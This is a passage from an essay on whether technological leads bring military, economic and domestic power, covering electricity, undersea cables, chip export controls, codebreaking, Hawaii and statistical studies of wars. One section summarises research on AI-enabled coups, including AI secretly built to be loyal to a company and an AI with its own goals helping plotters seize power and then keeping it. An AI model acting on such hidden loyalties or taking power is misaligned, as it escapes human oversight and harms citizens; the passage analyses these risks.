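- In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. It never did. Computers spread faster and further through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

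The Japanese case is the most useful of the three, because the two theories predicted different results and Ding's was right. It would be more convincing if Ding's theory relied less on hindsight. Drezner objects that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will be general-purpose. Wei and Solingen object that Ding does not specify beforehand which schools and institutions should spread a technology well, and so has to infer this from which country succeeded. They also ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies if it can replace workers and help spread itself. A shortage of engineers would then matter much less.

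Ding's claim is also about wealth more than power. He told ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, that his book explains how technology helped Britain become the leader in productivity and economic efficiency, and does not claim to explain everything behind its rise as a great power. The difference matters for the United States, which had the means to become the world's strongest military power but waited almost thirty years to do it. In 1913 its economy was more than twice the size of Britain's, but its regular army had only about 100,000 men, fewer than Belgium could mobilise.

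### Electricity and military power

Once a country does decide to arm, a general-purpose technology should help it both by improving many kinds of equipment at once and by making the factories that supply the army more productive. Ding and Allan Dafoe make this argument in *Engines of Power* (2021), using electricity as their example.

Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones and radio. It also let one officer aim and fire a ship's guns together, a system that about half of Britain's battle fleet had by 1914. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919, which made mass production much easier. Britain had 154 military aircraft when war broke out in 1914, and by the end of the war its factories were making 30,000 a year.

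People at the time were bad at predicting the military uses of electricity and radio. Newspapers and inventors expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did more than almost anyone to bring electricity into the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The navy then took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because captains disliked taking orders from people on shore. Radar, which uses a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888, became important only in the Second World War.

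Ding and Dafoe think general-purpose technologies such as electricity usually widen the gap between strong and weak militaries, because an army needs a large industry at home to supply equipment and trained people. Others have argued that civilian technologies narrow the gap by spreading quickly between countries. Ding and Dafoe's main evidence is Russia. The Russian navy was the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle, in 1904, and its electric mines were so good that Japan sent officers to study them. But Russia had few electrical engineers and imported many essential parts. In August 1914, one of the two Russian armies advancing into East Prussia had only 25 telephones. The Russians radioed their marching orders without properly encrypting them, and the Germans listened in and captured about 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

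Russia was also poor and had a badly run army, which might explain the whole failure. To rule this out, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, a much narrower technology. Russia had 18 modern submarines before the war, and the best were as good as any other country's, so its navy was evidently able to adopt new weapons.

This comparison supports their argument less than they hope. A poor country can gather enough skilled people for one small submarine service but not for an entire army, whether it lacks electricians in particular or educated people in general. Germany is harder to reconcile with their argument. It had the largest electrical industry in Europe, well ahead of Britain's, yet Britain won the wartime contest to intercept and read messages, largely because it owned the cables.

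Electricity took about forty years to have its main effects. Ding and Dafoe also conclude that if AI follows the same schedule from the early 2010s, its largest military effects will not come until about the 2050s, though they allow that adoption may be speeding up. People needed most of those forty years to redesign factories, train electricians and change their habits. AI that can do much of this work itself could shorten the delay a great deal.

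### The cables that Britain owned

British companies laid most of the early undersea telegraph cables, and in the early 1890s they owned about two-thirds of the world's cables by length. They had the ships and factories, and the best insulator, a tree gum called gutta-percha, came mostly from South-East Asia through British-ruled Singapore. Messages between other countries often passed through a British office because that was the cheapest route.

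The British government made it hard for an enemy to cut the empire's own connections. By 1902 it had a cable route around the world that touched land only on British territory. According to the historian Paul Kennedy, officials calculated in 1911 that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain.

Germany was much easier to isolate. Early on 5 August 1914, a few hours after Britain entered the war, a British cable ship cut all five of Germany's cables in the English Channel. British and allied forces soon captured or destroyed most of the radio stations in Germany's colonies. Germany could still reach the Americas by radio from its own territory, though anyone could intercept the signals, or by borrowing a neutral country's cables.

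The British could therefore collect a great many German messages, but they still had to decode them, and luck helped. In August 1914 a German cruiser, the *Magdeburg*, ran aground in the Baltic. The Russians recovered its codebooks and gave one to Britain. By the end of the year Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking office, had two more German naval codes. Britain's success thus owed a good deal to Russia, which had the worst military communications in Ding and Dafoe's comparison. Ding and Dafoe cite an assessment that radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines in that war.

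The most famous message came from Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister. On 16 January 1917 he proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war, and offered to help Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. He sent the proposal over the American cable from Europe, which President Wilson had let German diplomats use to discuss peace. The cable ran through Britain, and Room 40 read part of the message the next day.

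The British then had to use the message without revealing that they read American diplomatic traffic. They obtained a second copy from the telegraph office in Mexico City, so that the message would appear to have leaked there. They gave the text to the Americans in late February, and newspapers printed it on 1 March. Zimmermann removed any doubt about its authenticity by admitting he had written it. The United States declared war on 6 April.

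The Zimmermann telegram probably made America's decision to enter the war easier and more popular, but Ding and Dafoe's claim that it caused America to enter is too strong. Germany had begun sinking neutral merchant ships without warning on 1 February, and Wilson had already broken off diplomatic relations.

Britain's power over communications did not last long after the war. The American government did not want to depend on British radio as it had on British cables, so in 1919 it encouraged General Electric to buy the American branch of Marconi, the leading British radio company. In the 1920s short-wave radio could send messages across oceans much more cheaply than cables, and by the end of the decade the British cable companies were in financial trouble.

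### Hubs and the controls on advanced chips

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out a general theory of this kind of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Networks of trade, money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user wants to join where most others already are. If 20 countries all connect through one hub, they would need up to 190 separate lines, one for each pair, to do without it.

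A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main modern example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

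The two uses normally conflict, since a government can't read the messages of a country it has disconnected. Britain avoided this problem in 1914 because cutting Germany's own cables pushed German messages onto routes where it could listen. Farrell and Newman add that, besides controlling the hub, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub.

Advanced chips for AI are the most important current case. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML can supply the most advanced machines TSMC uses. The United States claims legal authority over chips made anywhere with American technology. Since October 2022 it has used this authority, with help from its allies, to deny China the best chips and the equipment to make them.

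The American government has changed its mind several times about which chips to deny China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip that Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) describes as about 18 months behind the company's best. The American government was to take 25% of the sales. In January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026), the Commerce Department stopped refusing licences for such chips by default and began to judge each application separately. Chinese officials reportedly told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research, according to Deccan Chronicle.

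The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulations' measure of computing power. An H200 chip counts for nearly 16,000 units, so about 750 of them would reach the limit. Exporters also need licences for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which American officials suspect of letting chips through to China. Before this, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, and for Chinese companies wherever they were.

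The controls have clearly affected trade. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Nvidia lost its entire share of the Chinese market and that Chinese companies had to change their plans for large AI models. They also worked harder on their own chips. Huawei's were still slower than Nvidia's, but good enough for many purposes. Some American officials concluded that selling China slightly older chips might slow its chip development more than refusing to sell.

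Economists have measured the cost to American companies better than the effect on China. In a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues looked at American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls of all kinds, not only on chips. The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% more than expected, a total loss of about $130 billion. Most of the suppliers did not replace the customers they lost.

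The controls' effect on Chinese AI is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe how it would have developed without them. China had been trying to make its own advanced chips for years before 2022. Smuggling and rented computers have also given Chinese developers more computing power than legal sales suggest, which is why the November rule exists.

The controls have probably given the United States some extra time, but they have also given China a strong reason to stop depending on American chips. A government that keeps a hub open can always threaten to close it, but each closure leads users to invest in alternatives. China controls hubs too. It refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping restrictions on exporting them. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend several of their newest measures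 against each other.

### Reading other people's messages

Reading a rival's secret messages is an unusual lead because it usually ends when the rival finds out. The best-known example is Ultra, the British name for intelligence from high-level enemy messages in the Second World War. Most of it came from messages enciphered on Enigma, the German armed forces' cipher machine. Polish mathematicians first broke the military Enigma in 1932 and gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. Alan Turing and others at Bletchley Park in England then designed machines that searched quickly for each day's settings.

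To protect the secret, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft within sight of a supply ship they had found through Ultra before attacking it, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found the ship. The public learned about Ultra only in 1974.

Ultra was most valuable in the Atlantic, where it let the British steer convoys away from waiting submarines. But the British lost this lead in February 1942, when the German submarine service added a fourth rotor to its machines. Bletchley could read almost none of the service's messages until December. Although each side believed its own messages were safe, the Germans were meanwhile reading a code that the Allies used for their convoys, and they kept reading it until mid-1943.

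Knowing the enemy's plans did not guarantee victory either. In May 1941 the British commander on Crete received a good outline of the coming German airborne attack but still lost the island. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history, estimated that Ultra shortened the war by at least two years. That seems too high, because the United States had atomic bombs by the summer of 1945, but few historians doubt that Ultra saved many ships and lives.

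AI has now also produced a codebreaking lead. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers used the company's AI to weaken HAWK, a new digital signature method, and to improve attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that internet users rely on. The weaknesses had existed since those methods were created. The companies had already told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose. The companies did not publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The newer American encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have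 these weaknesses, and both companies plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027.

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing it, and they argue that stopping would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

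The two companies gave up most of the long-term value of a secret by announcing it, so that everyone, including America's rivals, could start protecting themselves. Britain in 1940 would never have announced that it could read Enigma. The American government still learned of the weaknesses before other governments did, and presumably knows much more about them than the public does. It could in principle use them against anyone slow to protect themselves.

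That advantage is likely to be short-lived. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third could well do the same. Rivals can also defend themselves without matching the discovery, because the newer standards are public and anyone can adopt them. But adopting them won't protect messages already sent. If the weaknesses affect how computers agree on secret keys, an intelligence agency that has been storing encrypted foreign messages for years may be able to read them.

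## Whether a technological lead also concentrates power inside a society

Most of the leads described so far gave one state or people power over another, but a ruler can also use a technology against his own subjects. An agency that can read foreign governments' messages, for example, can usually read its own citizens' messages too. But a state can gain one kind of power without the other. In Japan, the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi confiscated farmers' swords and guns in 1588, and the shoguns of the next 250 years kept firm control at home while the country's weapons fell far behind Europe's.

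### Orwell's rule

George Orwell argued in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. In his view, the musket made the American and French revolutions possible, and smuggled rifles let Boers, Ethiopians and Moroccans fight for their independence. He thought every later advance in weapons had helped the state against the individual and industrial countries against poor ones.

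Orwell expected two or three giant states to own the atomic bomb, because making it took an enormous industrial effort. He thought these states would tacitly agree not to use it on each other and would rule everyone else. If the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, he thought, it might have caused a return to barbarism, but it might also have ended the centralised police state.

He was largely right about relations between the giant states. He also expected the bomb to make the position of subject peoples more hopeless, but within twenty years most of Europe's colonies were independent. Those that had to fight mostly used rifles and other light weapons, and no colonial power used the bomb against them. So the world's most powerful weapon may not be the dominant one in a particular conflict.

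Orwell's rule that expensive weapons favour despotism and cheap ones favour the common people works less well inside countries. Britain gave women the vote on equal terms with men in 1928, in the age of battleships and bombers, and far more countries were democracies in 2000 than in 1945. Louis XIV of France and Frederick the Great of Prussia were absolute monarchs whose armies carried muskets. English kings required their subjects to practise with the longbow, and when many subjects rebelled in 1381, the rebels lost. Orwell allowed for exceptions, but there are enough that the cost of weapons seems a fairly weak influence.

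Who controls the supply also matters. Orwell thought muskets were democratic partly because people could make them almost anywhere, but in the Pacific they came on foreign ships. Many tribes could reach a trader during New Zealand's Musket Wars, and no single ruler emerged there, as one did in Hawaii.

### Kamehameha's guns

The Hawaiian islands had four rulers when Captain Cook arrived in 1778. By 1810 Kamehameha, a nephew of one of them, ruled all the islands. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Army and Navy Kamehameha I* (1945) gives the traditional explanation, crediting his success to Western weapons and tactics and to foreign advisers such as the sailors John Young and Isaac Davis. The historian Paul D’Arcy goes through the battles one by one in *Transforming Hawai‘i* (2018) and thinks the guns were much less decisive than this account suggests.

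Kamehameha acquired Young, Davis and a ship's cannon in 1790, after one of his chiefs seized a small trading vessel and killed most of its crew. He invaded Maui that year with about 8,000 men. In the Iao Valley the defenders were packed between steep slopes, and the cannon killed so many that their bodies dammed the stream. But Maui's leading chiefs escaped over the mountains.

The cannon helped Kamehameha much less in his next campaign, against Keōua, a rival on his home island. Two of Keōua's warriors led a charge while the gunners were reloading and captured the cannon. Keōua's men also learned to squat in small holes when they saw the flash of a musket. In *Warfare Came Quickly to the Hawaiian Islands*, Downey (2026) reports finding a manuscript in Edinburgh in which the botanist Archibald Menzies described the holes after seeing them himself. Kamehameha finally removed Keōua by inviting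 him to a new temple and sacrificing him there.

Kamehameha's other rivals had guns and foreign gunners too, but they fell out with each other. Kahekili, who ruled Maui and Oahu, died in 1794, and his half-brother and his son Kalanikūpule were soon at war. Kalanikūpule won with the help of sailors from visiting ships. He then seized two of the ships and loaded all his guns onto them to attack Kamehameha. Just off Oahu, the surviving crew threw him overboard and sailed away with the guns. Kamehameha landed a few months later with around 10,000 men and 12 cannons and won at Nuuanu. According to reports from the following year, he lost 20 men and his enemy lost 300 to 500.

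Losses as one-sided as these suggest that guns mattered by 1795, though Kamehameha probably also had the larger army, and his lead in guns was partly due to Kalanikūpule's blunder. One account gives him 5,000 muskets that year. D'Arcy thinks 600 is closer, and the documents Downey cites, which list 400 muskets and 46 mounted guns in 1794, support the lower figure. D'Arcy's earlier article, *Warfare and state formation in Hawaii* (2003), stresses that Kamehameha's opponents had overextended themselves and were divided at crucial times. Kahekili had conquered Oahu in the 1780s, before foreign traders brought many guns, so a Hawaiian ruler could take several islands without a technological lead. Keeping them together was harder, and Kahekili's state broke up within months of his death.

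Kamehameha's conquests began to break up in 1796, when three districts of his home island rebelled while his army was away on Oahu. He crushed the revolt and made further revolts difficult. When he left Oahu, he took the young chiefs with him. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, an edict of 1795 forbade his subjects, on pain of death, to sell pigs and other provisions to foreign ships for anything but arms and ammunition. Punahou Bulletin's *Kamehameha I* adds that he took over the trade in sandalwood, which the chiefs had used to buy weapons and ships of their own. He also taxed everything sold to visiting ships. In 1816 one captain sailed from Hawaii to Oahu with more than fifty of the king's tax and rent collectors on board.

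When Kamehameha died in 1819, he left his guns to his son Liholiho and the care of his war god to a nephew, Kekuaokalani. By then the government had 40 to 60 cannons and several thousand muskets, and only its troops had kept up their training. Kekuaokalani rebelled that year to defend the old religion, and the royal army killed him in battle.

Foreign weapons probably did more to hold the kingdom together than to conquer it, but even with them the new king couldn't ignore the other chiefs. Before the battle he had given up the royal monopoly on sandalwood to keep their support. His father's widow, Ka‘ahumanu, had also announced that she would rule jointly with him, and the chiefs who held most of the land backed her. Power was much more concentrated than in 1778, but a small group held it rather than one man.

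### The stirrup

Visitors to Hawaii wrote down what they saw, so historians can check what effect the guns had. People can more easily tell neat, untestable stories about older inventions. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White argued that European feudalism came largely from the stirrup.

White reasoned that stirrups let a rider hold a lance under his arm and strike with the full weight of his horse. He thought stirrups had reached the Franks, who ruled most of what is now France and western Germany, in the early eighth century, and that their leader Charles Martel saw the military value of stirrups. Because horses, armour and training were expensive, Martel seized church land and gave it to men who would fight on horseback. This exchange of land for service grew into a society in which mounted nobles ruled over peasants.

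Other historians attacked nearly every step of White's argument. Peter Sawyer pointed out in 1963 that there was little evidence that the Franks had changed their way of fighting when White said they did. In 1970 Bernard Bachrach added that only 13 of 704 excavated men's graves from eighth-century Germany contained stirrups. Frankish campaigns consisted largely of sieges, in which a cavalry charge is useless. The Byzantines and the peoples of the Asian steppe had used stirrups earlier without becoming feudal. Many historians now think that local lords gained most of their power around the year 1000, if there was a sudden change at all. Susan Reynolds went further and argued that "feudalism" lumps together very different arrangements, in which case there was no single result for the stirrup to cause.

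White himself wrote that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to go through it. His argument is plausible at each step despite its problems, which is a good reason to be suspicious of similar arguments about newer technologies. Two simple checks would have exposed most of those problems: whether the device was in common use before the political change, and whether other societies that had the device changed in the same way.

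### Soldiers, workers and the vote

There is better evidence for a different link between technology and politics, in which people gain rights when rulers need large numbers of people. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies become more equal when a larger share of the population serves in the army. Campaigners in Sweden around 1900 demanded "one man, one gun, one vote". Britain's reform of 1918 increased the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million. It let men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead of 21, and took the vote away from most conscientious objectors for five years.

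Technology affects how many soldiers a ruler needs. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2014) studied the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that armies became enormous once railways could move and feed them, and argued that accurate long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. In other work, Scheve and Stasavage found that countries that fought the First World War with mass armies raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not. This shows that governments asked more of the rich when they were conscripting everyone else, but it is evidence about taxes rather than votes.

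Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) tested whether European governments extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 because they feared revolution. Unrest at home is a poor measure of that fear, because a government's own decisions about the vote can cause or calm it. Aidt and Jensen therefore used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, and found that these strongly predicted extensions of the vote. They found only some evidence that war did the same. The method isn't perfect, since a slump or a popular idea can cross a border and cause both a revolution in one country and a reform in the next. But the results suggest that governments extended the vote more because they feared revolution than because they needed soldiers.

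There are also many exceptions. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected parliament until 1906. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had two of the largest armies in history and no free elections. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war. Most Black Americans in the South could not vote until 1965, though Black soldiers had fought in both world wars. The political scientist Ronald Krebs argues that military service helps a group only if the group can use it to make a claim the government finds hard to reject.

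The same argument exists for workers. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* argues that the Industrial Revolution let democracies flourish because countries needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive. The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav found some support for the part about education. British members of parliament were more likely to support a 1902 law expanding public schooling if industries in their areas needed more skilled workers. But employers can badly need workers without giving them any rights. Cotton mills made slave labour in the American South more valuable, and slavery there expanded.

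### Why British workers waited so long

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson think that institutions and deliberate choices decide who gains from a technology. They discuss this argument, from their book *Power and Progress*, in Kaushik Viswanath's interview *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*. Johnson says that the wage gains many people expect everyone to get from better technology took about 120 years to arrive in Britain, from the 1720s to the 1840s, when children as young as six were still pushing coal carts underground.

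Acemoglu gives two reasons. Most of the new machines replaced workers instead of making them more productive, so employers had little reason to pay more. Britain was also far from democratic and had banned trade unions, so workers could not force employers to share the gains. In the United States after the Second World War, by contrast, new machines created skilled jobs as well as destroying unskilled ones. Unions accepted the machines but insisted that companies train their members to use them, and the government limited what the largest companies could do.

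Wage figures support Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that workers waited a long time to benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. The recovery is harder for them to explain, because wages began to rise quickly around 1840 but most working men in the towns got the vote only in 1867. Allen attributes the rise mainly to investment catching up with the new machines. But Parliament banned boys under ten from working underground in 1842, when few workers could vote. So institutions probably explain part of the improvement, through public pressure as well as the right to vote.

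A ruler who controls a technology tightly at home can also lose his lead abroad. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, contrasts Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's centrally controlled electronics city, with Silicon Valley, where many companies could try different ideas. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, but it missed the computer revolution. Frey thinks China is taking a similar risk by favouring companies for their loyalty. He accepts that central direction can work well for catching up, which fits China's progress with fighter aircraft, but argues that it works badly when nobody yet knows what to build.

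### Ruling without anyone's help

So far, even the most powerful rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders. In February 1917 soldiers in the Russian capital mutinied instead of firing on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But when a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the government found others who obeyed.

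Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, whose research is summarised in 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, argue that AI could remove this check altogether. An army of AI-controlled weapons might obey any order, even an unlawful one that human soldiers would refuse, so whoever controlled it could seize power without persuading anyone. That could be a head of state whom the weapons had to obey, a company that had secretly built them to be loyal to itself, or a hacker. An elected leader might also use AI to watch and undermine his opponents until nobody could challenge him.

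The same reasoning applies to civilian work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Hadshar points out that anyone running an operation that large has to convince those people that the work is at least acceptable. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. Strikes and uprisings would also become less effective, so a regime that relied on AI in this way could be very hard to remove.

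Oil states offer a partial test because their governments can live on oil money instead of taxes, though they still need human soldiers and police. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. If Haber and Menaldo are right, a government that stops needing its citizens' taxes does not necessarily take away their rights.

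Hadshar gives several reasons why power might stay distributed, one of which is that access to AI may spread. AI research might not speed up enough for one developer to pull far ahead, and competition could give ordinary people very capable systems. This would help, but citizens could have the same AI as their government and still have less power. Many Hawaiian chiefs had some muskets, but the king had thousands. A government could likewise run far more copies of an AI than its citizens could, and only its copies would control the army.

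Voters, courts, journalists and most powerful people would also resist a seizure of power, because they would lose from it. Successful coups in mature democracies are extremely rare, but plotters have needed many helpers, any of whom could refuse or talk. That record may not hold if plotters no longer need those helpers. 80,000 Hours proposes building a similar check into military AI by making it refuse to attack civilians and requiring several independent people to approve extreme actions. This seems sensible, provided that the people who want to seize power can't change the system.

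Would-be dictators may also distrust the AI, which might deter a careful one from attempting a coup. If the AI has goals of its own, it could help them seize power and then keep that power for itself. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, an online post of the research, notes that plotters would have to trust the AI with the seizure itself, when they could not easily use people to control it.

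History gives some reason to doubt that this fear would stop everyone. For centuries, Muslim rulers bought foreign slaves and trained them as soldiers, because men with no local ties would depend entirely on their master. In 861 such soldiers murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and in 1250 others took power in Egypt. Other rulers knew about these cases but kept buying slave soldiers.

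## What larger samples of wars and states show

Famous conquests are a biased sample, and two invented worlds show how badly they can mislead. In both worlds, a historian who collects every conquest finds 60 of them, and the conqueror had a clear technological lead in 40:

| | Conquered a rival | Conquered nobody | Share that conquered |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, states with a lead | 40 | 160 | 20% |
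| World A, states without a lead | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| World B, states with a lead | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| World B, states without a lead | 20 | 980 | 2% |

A lead makes no difference to the chance of conquest in World A, but it makes conquest ten times as likely in World B. World B differs only in having 900 more states that had no lead and conquered nobody.

Even in World B, the lead might not be the cause, because states with better weapons often also have more money and better-run armies. Statistical studies therefore try to adjust for these differences as well as count the failures.

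### Who wins battles

Biddle, who traced the Coalition's low losses in 1991 partly to Iraqi mistakes, tested the same idea on a much larger scale in *Military Power* (2004). He used three datasets, on wars, battles and weapons. He measured technology by how advanced weapons generally were at the time and by the gap between the two sides. The outcomes he studied were casualties, ground gained and how long the fighting lasted.

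Neither measure of technology had a strong or stable relationship with these outcomes. Population, military spending and number of soldiers predicted the winner little better than a coin toss. Biddle thinks this is because results depend on whether an army has learned to survive modern firepower by hiding, spreading out, keeping reserves well behind the front and letting small units act on their own. Biddle argues that better weapons have opposite effects depending on how armies use their forces, so an average over all battles shows very little effect.

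He also chose two battles in which better equipment should have decided the result. In March 1918 the Germans attacked near the Somme with few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers, and they broke through a shallow British defence. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks, aircraft and men than the Germans had. The attack failed against a deep, well-hidden German defence.

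The main weakness of the statistics is that none of the three datasets records how skilfully armies fought. Biddle had to use indirect signs, such as an army's nationality and whether results varied more as weapons grew deadlier. His theory predicts that they would, because skilled armies would cope while unskilled ones suffered more and more. But results could also vary more for other reasons, such as the growing number of poor countries with their own armies.

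Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, raises a different objection, that there is little reason to expect casualty ratios to track population or total spending, because the ratios measure how well each soldier fights and the other two measure how much a country has. In both world wars, Russia had plenty of soldiers but little equipment, so it sent many men into battle without rifles. An army whose soldiers fight better individually can also still be overwhelmed by a much larger one.

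Beckley therefore looked at economic development, usually measured by income per person. In 1850, for example, Britain's income per person was four times India's, although its economy was half the size. In hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the more developed side consistently outfought the less developed one, soldier for soldier. Once he allowed for development, culture and education no longer made a significant difference, and democracies fought somewhat worse than other states.

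This is better evidence for technology than Biddle found, but income per person reflects much more than weapons. Rich countries also have spare parts, doctors, and officers with years of training, and Beckley credits both equipment and skill. Buying weapons without these other advantages seems to have helped much less. In the mid-1930s Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States, but it had less than 3% of the world's manufacturing. It entered the Second World War with biplanes half as fast as Allied aircraft.

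Beckley and Biddle may well be describing the same armies, since countries that can build the best tanks can usually also afford to train the crews. Data on past battles cannot easily separate the effects of weapons from those of training, because few poor countries have had superb weapons and few rich ones have had untrained soldiers.

Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, studied battles from 1600 to 1973 and concluded that recent writers had put too much emphasis on technology and too little on having the larger force. Henderson and Bayer, in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, found that relative military capabilities had the largest effect on who won wars between states, followed by wealth and then democracy, which contradicts Biddle's coin-toss result. But the most commonly used index of capabilities combines military spending, number of soldiers, energy use, iron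 and steel, urban population and total population, with no direct measure of weapon quality.

### When the weaker side wins

Winning battles did not save the American position in Vietnam, so other researchers have counted wars instead. Ivan Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), collected wars since 1800 between very unequal opponents. A French Ministry of Defence note on the book reproduces his counts:

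| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

Over the two centuries, the stronger side won about 71% of these wars, but its win rate fell from each period to the next. Arreguin-Toft attributes the decline to strategy. If both sides fight the same way, for example with regular armies in open battle, the stronger one usually wins. If the weaker side answers a regular army with guerrilla war, it can drag the war out until the stronger side gives up. He argues that this pattern holds whatever weapons the two sides have.

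His measure of strength leaves out technology. He multiplied the size of each side's armed forces by its population, and counted a side as strong if the result was at least ten times its opponent's. By this measure, China would have counted as stronger than Britain in 1839. The declining success of strong states is therefore evidence about large states fighting small opponents, and only indirectly about technological leads.

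The wars also changed over the two centuries. By 1900 Europeans had conquered most of the peoples who were easiest to conquer, and their opponents in later wars could often get modern rifles and help from a rival great power. Strong states would probably have won less often even if they had stayed equally good at fighting.

It can also be hard to say who won. The book's publicity contrasts the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan with the American victory there in 2002, which took a few months, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. Arreguin-Toft might have recorded the American war as a win for the strong side if he had collected his data in 2003, and as a loss if he had collected it in 2022.

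In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson looked more directly at equipment. They collected 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and measured how mechanised each government's army was by its number of soldiers per vehicle. Governments with more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Governments were also more likely to lose if the rebels had foreign support or if they were occupying powers.

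Lyall and Wilson's explanation is that soldiers in vehicles learn less about the people around them. A nineteenth-century army on foot bought or took its food locally, so it had to deal with villagers every day. A mechanised army gets its fuel and food from its own bases, and its soldiers pass through a village without finding out who the insurgents are, which makes them more likely to punish the wrong people. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions that served in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, and found that the one that patrolled more on foot did better than the one with many armoured vehicles.

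This is the only major result here in which more advanced equipment is associated with losing. But almost all armies acquired vehicles after the First World War, in the same decades that nationalism spread and colonial rule lost support at home, so a study covering two centuries may not separate the effects of these changes. The two divisions compared in Iraq also served in different parts of the country and faced different insurgents.

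Later studies suggest that the effect of vehicles is more complicated. Mehrl's *Rage and the Machines* (2023) used new data for 1989 to 2016 and found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed. If vehicles only made armies less informed, mechanised armies should kill more civilians. The result doesn't refute Lyall and Wilson, because Mehrl did not measure who won, and vehicles could have two effects that cancel out. They might cause an army to kill more bystanders by mistake because it knows less, but also help it fight better, so that it feels less need to terrorise people.

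Van Wie and Walden studied American and British units as they rotated through Iraq, comparing what happened in a district before and after a unit with a different mix of vehicles took over. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, Van Wie concludes that both how commanders use a unit and how many vehicles it has matter. Biddle found something similar for tank battles.

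### Large states over thousands of years

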